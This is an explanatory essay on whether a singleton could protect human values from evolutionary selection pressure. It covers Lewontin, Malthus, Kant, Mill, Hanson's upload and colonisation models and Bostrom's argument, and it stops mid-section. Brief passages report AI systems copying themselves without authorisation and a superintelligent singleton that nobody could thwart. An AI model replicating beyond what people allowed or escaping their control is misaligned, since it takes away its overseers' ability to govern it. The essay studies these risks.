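# Could a central authority protect human values from selection pressure without destroying diversity?

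## What selection pressure, Malthusian conditions and a singleton are

Competition between people, firms and states rewards whatever helps them grow. Many of the things people value most, such as play, love, art and perhaps consciousness, may not help with growth, so competition could eventually remove them. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) argued that if the world is heading that way, only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, could change its course. Critics answer that a power strong enough to restrain competition everywhere could also end the variety and rivalry through which societies discover what is worth valuing and correct their mistakes.

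### How selection works

Selection pressure is the tendency of traits that help their bearers multiply or gain resources to become more common. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

- Individuals differ from one another (variation).
- Different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential growth).
- Offspring resemble their parents in whatever makes those rates differ (inheritance).

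While all three conditions hold, the make-up of the population changes. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) thinks Lewontin's may be the most commonly cited summary of the theory. The conditions don't include scarcity. Even when two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster gains a larger share of the population. Lewontin also doesn't specify how inheritance works, so traits can pass through genes or teaching.

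Lewontin also describes test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman's group in which an enzyme copied RNA molecules with occasional errors. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. Without it, both doubled every minute, so the mutant's advantage depended on the mixture around it. The fitness function is the rule that determines how fast each type multiplies, and changing the mixture changes this function. Bostrom points out that in human societies the mixture includes laws, institutions and other people's attitudes.

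Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) applied the same scheme to firms, with imitation replacing heredity, innovation replacing mutation and positive profits replacing natural selection. Nobody involved has to understand the process. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. Alchian stressed that a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, not as well as an ideal firm could. A competitor can therefore keep a pleasure that would otherwise put it at a disadvantage, such as long lunches, as long as all its rivals keep it too. Once one rival gives it up, the others come under pressure to do the same.

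Customs can spread in this way too. The Cultural Evolution Society's *What is cultural evolution?* uses the past tense of "to chide" as an example. Some people say "chid" and others say "chided". Children and adults pick up whichever form they hear, and if "chided" is easier to remember, it becomes more common. In *Cultural Evolution* (2024), the psychologist Alex Mesoudi counts norms and institutional rules among the things people inherit socially. People learn them from peers as well as parents, which makes cultural change faster.

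Lewontin himself was one of the sceptics about extending natural selection to culture, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007). In 1999 he and Joseph Fracchia argued that culture has no real counterpart of reproduction or natural selection, and that the evolutionary scheme leaves out the power relations and particular histories that explain why cultures change. Researchers in the field have partly conceded the point, and few now believe that ideas generally copy themselves as genes do. But the worry about human values depends only on the weaker claim that some customs and institutions become more common because they work better in their surroundings. That claim seems hard to deny, though it allows only much looser predictions than genetics does.

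Software is an odd case because computers copy files exactly, so a program that spreads by copying its own file multiplies without changing. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) therefore built tiny language models (programs that learn to continue a text) that reproduce with errors. Each model writes out a text that serves as its genome. The computer runs this text as a program, which trains the next model on the same text. Hintze let 100 models compete for a fixed amount of computation. Over 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92% because of two mutations.

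Two other lineages in the same work are more relevant to what happens to play and art. One carried 100 facts that did nothing for its reproduction. After 300 steps, 26 of the fact lines had mutated and the model could answer 84 of the 100 questions, while its ancestor had answered all of them. The other carried a short story. Hintze scored this lineage partly on how few resources it used to reproduce, and two deletions cut the story from 2,141 bytes to 1,282, so every later copy took fewer resources. These were toy models in a sealed environment, and a story that a program copies without reading is a poor stand-in for literature. Still, the facts decayed even though nothing selected against them, because reproduction did not depend on them.

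Exact copying would prevent such decay, but not selection between programs that already differ. A population that starts with copies of both a hard-working program and an easygoing one has variation and inheritance.

Researchers disagree about how close real AI systems are to open selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) points out that, for now, people decide which systems receive computing power, and so which lineages grow. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguished such "breeder" settings from open "ecosystem" settings, a distinction Rana and Singh (2026) take up in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, and warned that AI might pass from the first to the second. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks they overstate how near this is. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) answers that AI systems have already copied themselves without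 authorisation. They regard this as a possible route into an ecosystem setting, though not yet a result of evolution.

### A small advantage over a long time

Suppose one type of agent puts everything into growth and grows 3% a year. Another type spends a little on other things and grows 2%. The faster type starts as 1% of the population, so the ratio of fast to slow is 1 to 99. Each year this ratio rises by a factor of 1.03/1.02, or about 1.0098. After *t* years it is

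(1/99) × (1.03/1.02)^*t*

The two types are equal when (1.03/1.02)^*t* reaches 99, which gives *t* = ln 99 / ln(1.03/1.02), or about 471 years. The ratio grows by another factor of 99 over the next 471 years, so the faster type holds 99% after about 942 years.

| Year | Share of the faster type | Size of the slower type (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 236 | 9% | 107 |
| 471 | 50% | about 11,000 |
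| 707 | 91% | about 1.2 million |
| 942 | 99% | about 126 million |

For the first two centuries, an observer might see little cause for alarm. If the faster type began as one in a million instead of 1%, it would be ten thousand times rarer but would take only three times as long, about 1,416 years, to reach half the population. The size of the advantage matters much more. With a gap of a tenth of a percentage point (2.1% against 2%), rising from 1% to half would take about 4,700 years.

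In the last column, the slower type never shrinks. It grows by 2% every year and ends up 126 million times its original size, while its share falls from 99% to 1%. Bostrom separates two senses of being outcompeted. A type may lose its resources and die out, or it may live on, perhaps in undiminished numbers, as an ever smaller part of the whole. He thinks the second would also be a disaster, because the faster type would use up resources that could have gone to better purposes. Someone who cares more about good lives continuing than about what fraction of the universe they fill could reasonably find it much less troubling.

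However, this reassuring interpretation requires room for the population to grow. In the example, the whole population grows about 12.5 billion-fold in 942 years. If the total could not grow but the growth rates still differed by the same ratio, the slower type would fall from 99 of every 100 places to 1. The example also assumes that both rates stay constant throughout, that nobody changes type and that neither type robs the other.

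### The Malthusian condition

Thomas Malthus, an English political economist writing around 1800, argued that when workers' incomes rise, more of their children survive. The larger workforce then pushes wages back down until average income is about enough for subsistence. This state is called the Malthusian condition. Under it, a better plough raises incomes only for a while, but it leaves a larger population. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested the idea on pre-industrial societies, using differences in land between countries. They found that better technology led to larger populations but not to significantly richer ones.

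Selection is harshest under Malthusian conditions, because an agent living at subsistence has nothing to spare. Any resources it uses on a pastime that brings no return reduce its own chances of survival or its children's. Selection threatens only pastimes of this kind, so Malthusian life can still include joy. People danced and joked long before industry, and these habits presumably helped them survive or raise children in some way.

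Since the industrial revolution, average income has risen far above subsistence because the economy has grown faster than the population. Bostrom gives two reasons why population did not catch up. Most people do not want as many children as they could support, and humans reproduce slowly. A couple can have at most about one child per year, and that child cannot reproduce for about 15 years.

The first reason seems strange if we consider only genetic selection, but less so if customs are inherited too. People learn habits from many others besides their parents, so a habit can spread even if those who adopt it have fewer children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the classic case of falling birth rates among Italian women. Birth rates have since fallen much further. IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*, a summary of the 2024 United Nations projections, gives a world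 average of 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. The UN expected world population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly.

Bostrom does not think this escape is permanent. He calls the present an evolutionary disequilibrium because human desires evolved in a world without contraception and have not yet adapted to it. Some groups already show what that adaptation might look like. He cites research from the 1950s which found that women among the Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control, had nine children on average. Population projections for this century cannot show whether the escape will last, because a small high-fertility group can take centuries to become a large one, as the table shows.

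Technology could remove the second brake much faster. An upload, a hypothetical software copy of a human mind, could duplicate itself almost at once, and the copy would need no childhood. Bostrom suggests that a population of uploads might double in days or less. One that doubled every week would be about a thousand times larger after ten weeks, and no economy has ever grown nearly that fast. Even settling space at the speed of light would only delay the shortage, because reachable resources would grow only as a power of time, while the population could grow exponentially. Unless something limited the copying, income would fall back towards subsistence.

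### What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The United Nations is not a singleton because it has neither power. Even a true world government would not be one if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

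A singleton could take many forms. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. The machine might stay almost invisible in daily life and enforce only a few background conditions, such as security.

His strangest example of a singleton has no ruler. It starts with a moral code that requires its followers to favor one another. Once enough people follow the code and can check who else does, outsiders gain by joining, and the code may become universal. If it is detailed enough to coordinate the whole society's actions, the code and its followers together are a singleton. A singleton could also arise through convergence, if all advanced cultures came to hold basically the same values.

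According to Bostrom, all of these can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by not doing so. In the growth example, a levy that cut the faster type's annual growth rate by one percentage point would hold it at 1% of the population indefinitely. A singleton could impose such a levy everywhere, and there would be no outside rivals to gain from the slower growth.

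A singleton may not want to protect human values. LessWrong's *Singleton*, an entry in the wiki of an online forum on rationality and AI, notes that a singleton might even wipe out the civilisation it controls. The phrase "central authority" fits only a singleton that deliberately protects chosen values.

### Which diversity is at stake

"Diversity" can mean at least three things when people ask whether a singleton would destroy it. Diversity of traits is variety in what agents are like and how they live, including their abilities, temperaments, arts and pastimes. Diversity of values is variety in what they care about and think good. Diversity of institutions is variety in the rules and organisations they live under, such as states, legal systems, churches and firms.

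Central authority and uniform values do not always occur together. One legal system can govern a city of many faiths, and two rival states can hold nearly the same values. Bostrom's examples of singletons also differ in how diverse their values would be. A world republic could leave people's values as varied as they are now while placing all their institutions under one authority. If a singleton instead arose because every culture came to agree, much of the diversity of values would have been lost before it formed. Competition does not reliably preserve diversity either. In the growth example, one type ends up with 99% of the population even though nobody suppresses the others.

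It also matters whether an authority can take the variety away. Bostrom says that a singleton could contain a great many agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and that a good one might deliberately maintain different societies within itself. In the 2004 paper he adds that a singleton need not forbid experiments, because it could still step in later if one turned out badly. That would reassure people who fear the experiments, but it also means that every experiment would need the singleton's permission to continue.

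Other variety is independent and would survive even if the authority wanted it gone. A neighbouring country is one example, since a government cannot simply abolish it. People can flee there, copy its inventions or point to it when they demand reform at home. Some cases fall in between, such as a federal constitution that a central government could overturn only with great difficulty.

A singleton by definition rules out a variety of independent institutions at the highest level, since a state that could defy it would threaten its supremacy. According to LessWrong, a singleton could allow diverse forms of organisation within strict limits, but it would remove the choice between ruling systems. Most diversity of traits, and much of the diversity of values, could survive under a singleton that chose to allow it. It is harder to say whether diversity that depends on the singleton's permission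 could expose and correct the singleton's mistakes.

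## Before 2000: fears of a world monarchy and the first models of unchecked competition

European philosophers of the 18th and 19th centuries asked what people would lose if one power, or one set of customs, absorbed all the others. In the 1990s, the economist Robin Hanson asked what would happen if no such power existed and competition continued unchecked.

### Kant on universal monarchy

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant compared independent states to people living without a government. Each state judges its own case, and none can safely rely on the others' promises. The obvious remedy is a common government, which Kant accepted in principle in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that states ought to give up their lawless freedom and form a growing state of nations that would eventually include every people on earth. Because states refuse to do this, he settled for a widening league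 that would prevent war but have no power to coerce its members.

Kant feared unity by conquest. Every ruler, he wrote, would like to secure lasting peace by ruling the whole world. But he argued that a government's laws lose force as its territory grows, and that the result is a soulless despotism, which destroys the "seed of good" and finally collapses into anarchy. A world monarchy would therefore fail even to keep the peace, the one benefit for which people might have tolerated it. Kant preferred separate states, although he regarded that arrangement as already a condition of war.

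Kant's claim that laws weaken with distance was plausible when orders travelled by horse. It is much less obvious for an authority with instant communication and reliable means of enforcement. If the claim is wrong, Kant loses his reason for expecting a world monarchy to collapse, but the monarchy could still be despotic, and it might last much longer than he expected.

Kant thought that differences of language and religion prevent a world monarchy, though they also bring mutual hatred and pretexts for war. He hoped that as cultures developed, peoples would agree on more principles, and that peace would then rest on a balance between vigorous rivals rather than on everyone's weakness. Trade would help by giving states a selfish reason to avoid war. He doesn't seem to have worried that growing agreement on principles might also weaken the barriers to a single ruler.

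In an earlier essay, *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Kant had explained why such a ruler would probably govern badly. People abuse their freedom unless someone above them enforces the law, so they need a master. But the master is also human, and needs a master too. Electing a group of rulers doesn't help, because each of them would also need one. Kant called a complete solution impossible. By 1795 he was more hopeful about single states, and thought that even a "nation of devils" could live under good laws if its constitution set their selfish aims against one another.

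In the 1784 essay, though, part of the discipline on a state comes from its neighbours. A state that neglects its culture loses influence to them, and one that restricts its citizens' freedom damages its trade and so becomes weaker abroad. A world state would have no neighbours, so neither penalty would apply. Kant did not use this as an argument against a world state, but it seems to merit as much weight as the argument about distance. He did warn that even a peaceful union of states carried some danger that the "vitality of mankind may fall asleep". He also saw that rivalry left the rulers of his day with no money for public education, because they had committed all of it to future wars.

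### Mill on experiments in living

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill gives a fuller account of the purpose of variety. He starts from the premise that people are fallible and that most of their truths are half-truths, and he applies this to ways of living as much as to opinions. He argues that the worth of a way of life has to be shown in practice, by people who choose to try it at their own risk and without harming others. He calls these trials "experiments of living", though later writers usually say "experiments in living".

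Mill expected only a few people's experiments to improve on established practice. He wanted the freest possible scope for unusual conduct so that, in time, it would become clear which of it deserved to become custom. He also thought that without those few people, existing customs would decay, because everyone else would keep following them after forgetting the reasons for them.

His second argument doesn't depend on discovery. People differ in what makes them happy and what helps them develop, and a man can't even get a coat that fits unless someone makes it to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from. So an authority that had found the best way of life for most people would still do harm by imposing it on everyone.

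Mill's historical evidence is Europe, which he thought owed its progress entirely to its "plurality of paths". Individuals, classes and nations had tried very different things, and each had found something valuable. Mill says that those on each path were intolerant of the others and would gladly have forced everyone else to join them, but their attempts rarely had lasting success, and in time each accepted the good the others offered. This variety survived because nobody was strong enough to end it, which makes it independent in the sense used in the previous section.

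Mill used China as a warning. He believed that it had stood still for thousands of years because it had excellent customs and an efficient system for teaching them to everyone. This is a Victorian caricature of Chinese history, and comparing two civilisations could not establish the cause even if the description were accurate. Mill also wrote that if the Chinese were ever to improve further, it would have to be through foreigners. That remark matters for the argument about singletons because a world that had settled on one set of customs would have no foreigners.

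Mill worried less about a world government than about public opinion, which he thought was already making people alike, helped by schooling, trade, better communications and the levelling of social ranks. He expected this to become harder to reverse over time, because people who have lived without diversity for a while can no longer imagine it. However, in the first chapter of *On Liberty*, he allowed despotism over "barbarians", provided that it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. This exception fits badly with the rest of his argument, because it requires a ruler who already knows what improvement is.

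Mill imagined machines in human form that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles and even say prayers. He thought replacing people with them would be a considerable loss, because it matters what people are as well as what they do, but he did not consider what would happen if the machines were cheaper.

### Hanson's economics of copied workers

Hanson took up a version of that question in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He supposed that engineers would learn to scan a brain and model its small parts before anyone knew how to design a human-level intelligence. They could then run the model on a computer without understanding the whole brain, much as a programmer can move software to a new machine without understanding it. The resulting uploads would have ordinary human motives, and human labour would still be valuable because nothing else could replace it. AI has since advanced far faster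 than brain modelling, so this order of events now looks unlikely. The argument about wages would apply to any worker that could be copied cheaply, but the argument about human values applies only if the workers start as human minds.

His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and has no strong feelings about whether there should be more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would have to start without her possessions, job or spouse. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether it could earn some minimum income. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can even borrow the money for its own computer brain and body and repay the loan from its earnings.

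Hanson gives no equations here, but the rule is easy to write down. Let *w* be the wage, *d* the loan payment and *m* the lowest income at which she thinks life worth living. She goes on making copies as long as

*w* − *d* ≥ *m*

Every copy adds to the supply of lawyers and so pushes the wage *w* down. Suppose the wage starts at 100 and the loan payment is 20. A lawyer whose minimum is 70 stops copying herself when the wage reaches 90. Another, whose minimum is 30, continues until it reaches 50. By then there are more contract lawyers than ever, but the first one has lost her trade, and a large share of those working are copies of the second. Wages fall this way even if most uploads refuse to copy themselves, as long as a few are willing and there are too many of them to agree to keep wages up.

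Hanson described two points at which wages could stop falling. They might stop when hardly any capable upload thought another copy was worth making. Otherwise they would stop at subsistence, where any further cut in living standards would reduce a worker's output so much that the worker couldn't afford even the lower standard. If people's values stayed as they are, wages would stop at the first point, because few people would choose to live at subsistence.

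But Hanson expected values to change. A copy inherits its original's values almost perfectly, so the population would soon consist mostly of people who value life even when it is hard. Lenders would speed this up by looking for the capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, because they are the most likely to repay. The values of a few early uploads would soon dominate, and after that, values could change only as fast as individuals change with age or under extreme circumstances.

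In the long run this process favours the uploads whose choices bring their line of copies the highest long-term financial return, rather than those who make the most copies. Uploads who copied themselves for pleasure would multiply for a while and then fall behind in wealth. The winners would keep whatever leisure made them more productive and give up the "frills". They would treat the deletion of a failed copy as no worse than forgetting a party where they had been drunk. Hanson thought the desire for children would be the hardest value to change, but children would be a poor investment when a trained adult could be copied immediately.

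Variety would suffer too. If scanning a brain stayed expensive, or if computers were already very fast when uploading began, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. But Hanson says that a large family of copies would think too much alike to do well in creative trades, and that someone with a million copies would try hard to be different from them.

Hanson nevertheless thought the change would be good on the whole. He expected total wealth to rise, and ordinary people who owned shares in the firms that lent to uploads could stop working and still get richer. The copies would be poor, but they would have chosen this, as parents choose children over a life of leisure. People who did not want to be copied would have to accept leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage", the second of Bostrom's two ways of being outcompeted.

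That outcome requires the uploads to respect the property of people whom they vastly outnumber. Hanson pointed out that groups within a well-integrated society rarely seize power, even when they could. If short people killed all the tall people tonight, he argued, blond people might be next. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because uploads might think hundreds of times faster than their neighbours, while short and tall people think at the same speed and need the same things to live.

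### Hanson's model of the colonisation race

The 1994 argument needs employers, lenders and contracts. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson worked out what selection would do with nothing but empty territory and a rule that whoever arrives first keeps it. Colonists send out "seeds", small craft that land at "oases" such as stars. A seed grows into a colony there, and the colony then launches seeds of its own. The main variables are:

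- *s*, the time a colony spends growing before it launches its seeds
- *R*, the resources it has by then, after paying the fixed costs of launching
- *v* and *h*, the speed of a seed and its hardness, meaning how well it withstands dust and cosmic rays
- *C*, the cost of one seed, which depends on *v* and *h*
- *x*, the distance a seed travels
- *A*, the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the journey
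- *Q*, the chance that a surviving seed finds its oasis unoccupied

A colony can launch *R*/*C* seeds, and on average *G* = *R*/(*C* × *A*) of them survive. One generation takes *T* = *s* + *x*/*v* years, if *s* includes the time a seed needs to stop, so the colonists' average speed is *x*/*T*. At the very front every oasis is still free, so *Q* is 1.

A colony that saves its resources for longer can launch more seeds, but it loses time. The table shows a simplified case in which all seeds travel 10 light years at half the speed of light, one in 100 survives, and a colony's resources double every five years.

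| Years spent growing | Seeds launched | Survivors (*G*) | Average speed (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 0.5 | 22% |
| 30 | 100 | 1 | 20% |
| 35 | 200 | 2 | 18% |
| 40 | 400 | 4 | 17% |
| 45 | 800 | 8 | 15% |

Colonists who leave after 25 years are the fastest, but they die out because each colony leaves only half a successor on average. Those who wait 45 years multiply eightfold in every generation, but they take 6,500 years to reach a point 1,000 light years away, while the 30-year colonists take 5,000. Whenever *G* is above 1 at the front, some colonists can leave a little earlier, still grow in number and pull ahead. The front is stable only when nobody can do this any more. Hanson writes this condition as the largest possible *x*/*T* for which *G* is at least 1, so on average only one of the seeds a frontier colony launches survives to found another colony.

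A frontier colony therefore has nothing to spare. If a 30-year colony in the table spent a tenth of its resources on music, it would need about nine more months to launch the same number of seeds. That delay is only 1.5% of a generation, but if every generation did the same, the colony's descendants would arrive 76 years late after 100 generations.

Colonists at the front would also pay far more for tougher seeds. Suppose that one seed in a trillion survives, and that the risk per light year is constant. Halving that risk reduces *A* to its square root, so that one seed in a million survives. Each tougher seed is then a million times as likely to survive as a plain one, and colonists would pay up to a million times more for it.

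Hanson was especially interested in what happens far behind the front, where most of the colonised universe would lie. Chance delays make some seeds fall behind, and they find many oases already taken. Their colonies grow for longer before launching, but Hanson assumed that they keep their ancestors' preferences. They therefore hurry after the front instead of building lasting civilisations, and very few colonists stay. He compared the process to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Starlight and the mass of stars might likewise survive the race, if using them takes too long to yield a return.

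Hanson wanted to explain why astronomers see no trace of other civilisations. One survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars had found that surrounding matter intercepts less than 1% of each star's light. Under his model, we would expect this long after a wave of colonists had passed. But he acknowledged that we would equally expect it if almost no star system ever produces colonists, so we can't use the lack of visible civilisations to judge whether the model is right. Wreckage from old launch sites, or a distant front of new colonies, would be much better evidence.

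The result holds only if colonists vary in their values, colonies are free to act on those values, and the process runs for enough generations for selection to take effect. *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe quickly, notes that the short hops in Hanson's model produce its many generations. With long-range flights there would be few, and the colonists might behave quite differently.

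The assumption about property is even more important. If someone could enforce claims to distant stars, colonists would have no need to race for them. In a mailing-list discussion in March 1998, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that other colonists could punish anyone who broke the rules. Hanson replied that the resources needed to catch someone who had got ahead of the wave would grow roughly exponentially with the lead, and that by the time enforcers arrived, new seeds would have been in flight for years. Even if colonists with a common ancestry kept order in their own region, they would still fear falling behind neighbouring regions. Dai thought this pressure might apply only at the borders. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long, but said that someone would have to work out a model to find out.

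Hanson left property rights out of the model partly for convenience. He explained that without them he could predict colonists' behaviour from selection alone, while with them it would also depend on what the colonists happened to value, which he did not know how to predict. The model therefore shows what happens if nobody can restrain the race, but gives little guidance on how likely that is.

Another gap is the slower colonists who might follow the pioneers. In April, Hanson agreed that these "squatters" sounded plausible and said that he had not modelled them. The finished paper allows for later waves whose members have very different preferences and use what the first wave left behind. If the first wave leaves most resources unused, people who like music might still inherit a great deal.

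### What each line lacked

In the 1784 essay, Kant considered something close to selection among states when he asked whether they might collide and recombine like particles of matter until one appeared that could maintain itself. He thought such a lucky accident could hardly occur, and he preferred to believe in a purpose in nature. He therefore never asked which kinds of state, or which values, would survive the rivalry he relied on.

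Mill's account has a similar gap. In *On Liberty*, good customs spread because other people come to see that they are good, whereas Hanson's lawyer spreads because she works for less. A hard way of life whose followers multiply quickly is also an experiment in living, and it could displace all the others without anyone admiring it. Mill's condition that experiments must not harm others might not prevent this, since all she does is accept a lower wage.

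Bostrom later drew on Hanson's papers for the economics of uploads and the race for unclaimed resources, but the papers do not consider how a central authority might misrule. The 1998 model contains no authority, although Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. In 1994 he mentioned world government only to ask whether a ban on copying could work. Hanson thought that without a world government or strong agreements between states, some country would develop uploads despite a ban, and that even under a world government, people might use cryptography to hide their copies. To find them, a government would need the power to search every computer on earth, and Kant's question of who would be the master's master would then apply to it.

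## 2001 to 2004: Bostrom's case that only a singleton could control evolution

Bostrom circulated a draft of *The Future of Human Evolution* in May 2001 and finished the essay in 2004. He also outlined the argument in an appendix to *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of ways humanity could die out or permanently lose most of its potential. Hanson's papers had described what unrestrained competition might do, and Bostrom wanted to know who could restrain it and how.

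The outline has eleven steps, and Bostrom offered it as a suggestive story rather than a proof. The finished essay has a tighter structure, which comes down to eight premises and a conclusion:

1. The activities and states of mind that people value became common because they once helped their bearers survive and reproduce. Nothing guarantees that they will go on helping.
2. New technology, above all the copying of minds, could make selection much faster than it is now.
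3. If the valued traits stop helping, agents who give them up will outcompete agents who keep them.
4. That would be a disaster, even if some of the agents who keep them survive.
5. Only two things could prevent it. Either the more competitive agents never arise, or the fitness function changes so that they lose their advantage.
6. Trying to keep them from arising would fail, or would take a society too rigid to be worth having.
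7. Changing the fitness function in one part of the world would fail too, because rivals elsewhere would overtake that part.
8. Only a singleton has no rivals elsewhere.

Therefore, if the valued traits do stop helping, only a singleton could save them.

Bostrom does not claim that they will stop helping. He writes that there is no strong reason to believe it or to disbelieve it.

### Why a good record proves little

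Bostrom disputes the view that past progress shows evolution will keep leading somewhere good. He calls this view Panglossian, after Pangloss, the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. Its evidence is that life on Earth went from simple replicators to people who write music, and that the last few centuries have brought longer lives and far more knowledge.

One of Bostrom's objections is that we can't judge the odds of success from our own past, because observers exist only where life survived long enough to produce them. Suppose life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose. Observers could exist only on the remaining planets, so all of them would look back on an unbroken run of success, however bad the odds had been. The objection applies to the steps that were necessary for observers to exist. It doesn't apply to the recent rise in living standards, since people in 1700 could observe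 the world without it.

Bostrom explains recent history by the evolutionary disequilibrium described earlier. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as they let him, but hardly anyone does this. If technology and society stayed as they are now, people might come to want descendants for their own sake, or develop an instinctive dislike of contraception.

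Uploads could multiply without first developing new desires, because a few people who already liked the idea of copying themselves would be enough. Bostrom argues that a welfare programme would soon go bankrupt, at any plausible rate of economic growth, if it guaranteed every upload a minimum income and let them all copy themselves freely. For example, suppose the economy doubles every year and the number of uploads doubles every month. After one year, 4,096 times as many uploads share twice the income, so the average income has fallen to about a two-thousandth of its original level.

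### Minds without anyone inside, and work without joy

Bostrom describes two ways in which a growing, ever more complex civilisation could lose what people value. In the first, engineers learn to separate the parts of an uploaded mind, such as its arithmetic or its language, and connect them with parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard work together more easily and so earn more, which pushes everyone towards the standard. An upload with accounts to do can then rent time on an arithmetic module instead of keeping the skill herself. Later she rents a language module to put her thoughts into words, and finally an executive module that scans her goals and runs her affairs. Others may prefer to do all this themselves, as some people like to knit their own cardigans, but they will be less efficient and will lose out over time.

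The economy might end up consisting of single modules and vast colonies of modules. Bostrom compares these with companies and states, which are complex and powerful but, as most people assume, feel nothing beyond what their members feel. We close down a company without remorse once it no longer does anybody any good. A world made up entirely of such things could be rich and technologically advanced but have nobody in it to benefit. Bostrom fears that none of the machines would be conscious. He does not object to their being machines, because he sees no basic moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon.

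This would happen only if splitting minds up were efficient. Bostrom admits that it might not be, because an arithmetic module and a language module might have to fit together so closely that the most efficient unit is about the size of a human mind. But he sees no good reason to count on this. Human minds may be the best design only for brains that can't be copied and that exchange information as slowly as ours do.

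The first scenario also requires that doing without consciousness be efficient, and readers disagreed about that from the start. In the October 2004 mailing-list discussion where Bostrom announced the finished essay, Jeff Medina argued that engineers would gain nothing by removing conscious experience, since blind people do not outcompete sighted ones. He also doubted that anyone could remove it from a sufficiently intelligent being that thinks about its own thoughts. Michael Wilson replied that human subjectivity results from our poor insight into our own minds, and that any design that preserved it would waste computing power. Medina's comparison is weak because blind people lack information as well as an experience, but Wilson offered no evidence either, and the first scenario depends on his view being correct.

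In the other scenario, everyone stays conscious but does nothing except work. Bostrom lists things that arguably give human life its meaning when people enjoy them for their own sake, including humour, love, games, art, friendship, parenting and sport. The fittest agents of the future might do none of these and instead spend all their time on intense, repetitive labour that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

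Such workers might still be happy. When Bostrom returned to this question in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he thought it unclear whether uploads would enjoy working all the time, according to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 18*. Selection would probably favour people who like work, and uploads would suffer no injuries, but nobody knows whether happiness makes a worker more productive. One participant in the group argued that even very poor uploads could live without pain, hunger or sickness, in surroundings we would find luxurious. Another answered that they could do so only as long as the luxury did not distract them. Both could be right, in which case uploads would live comfortable and even cheerful lives with nothing in them but work. That would trouble someone who values love or art in itself, though not necessarily someone who thinks only happiness matters.

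### Art and play as display

The disequilibrium cannot explain why people dance and joke, because our ancestors in the Ice Age presumably did so too. One explanation is that such behaviour advertises qualities that others cannot easily see. Only a healthy peacock can bear the burden of a big tail, so peahens that prefer big tails get healthy mates. A witty speech or a lavish party might show intelligence, wealth or good allies. If agents in the far future still need to impress each other, play and art might survive competition because of the effort and resources they require.

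Bostrom gives three reasons not to count on this. First, many extravagant displays in nature serve to attract mates, but uploads would reproduce by copying. Second, advanced agents could prove their qualities with fewer resources. A bank deciding on a loan looks at account statements and pays little attention to the applicant's watch. Similarly, an auditing firm could inspect an agent directly and certify what it found, so honest agents would no longer need extravagant displays, though deception would still take a lot of resources. Third, a display can use up resources without being worth anything in itself. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of their own wealth. Competition might preserve that kind of display but not music.

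The point about auditing seems the most damaging. The point about mates leaves out displays aimed at allies and rivals, which uploads would still have. But an auditor could replace those displays too, if it could check what they are meant to prove. Bank statements are better evidence of wealth than of loyalty, so displays of character might still serve a purpose. Later in the essay, however, Bostrom supposes that scanning a mind could reveal its commitments, which would make even those displays unnecessary.

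### Surviving as a minority

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for conscious beings who spend some of their resources on activities they value for their own sake. Their competitors are fitness-maximisers, who spend everything on multiplying or gaining resources. As in the growth example at the start, the slower-growing type may die out, or keep growing while its share shrinks towards zero.

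In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom argues that which of these two outcomes occurs depends on how well property rights are enforced. If enforcement were almost perfect, even over cosmic distances, eudaemonic agents would survive with a smaller share of resources. Without such enforcement they would probably die out, because they would be competing with fitness-maximisers for the same resources and would be less efficient. But enforcement can protect only what somebody already owns. In the 2004 essay, Bostrom adds that eudaemonic agents might claim a little new territory, but fitness-maximisers would reach most of it first.

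He seems to have become more pessimistic about the milder outcome. In 2002, he wrote that a shrinking share could count as an existential catastrophe, depending on how much potential was lost. In 2004, he simply called it a disaster because of the wasted resources. That reasoning holds only if the eudaemonic agents could otherwise have used those resources.

### Keeping the competitors from arising

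Bostrom rejects the argument that we should do nothing because the fitter type deserves to win. He imagines a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter, but nobody would call their victory good.

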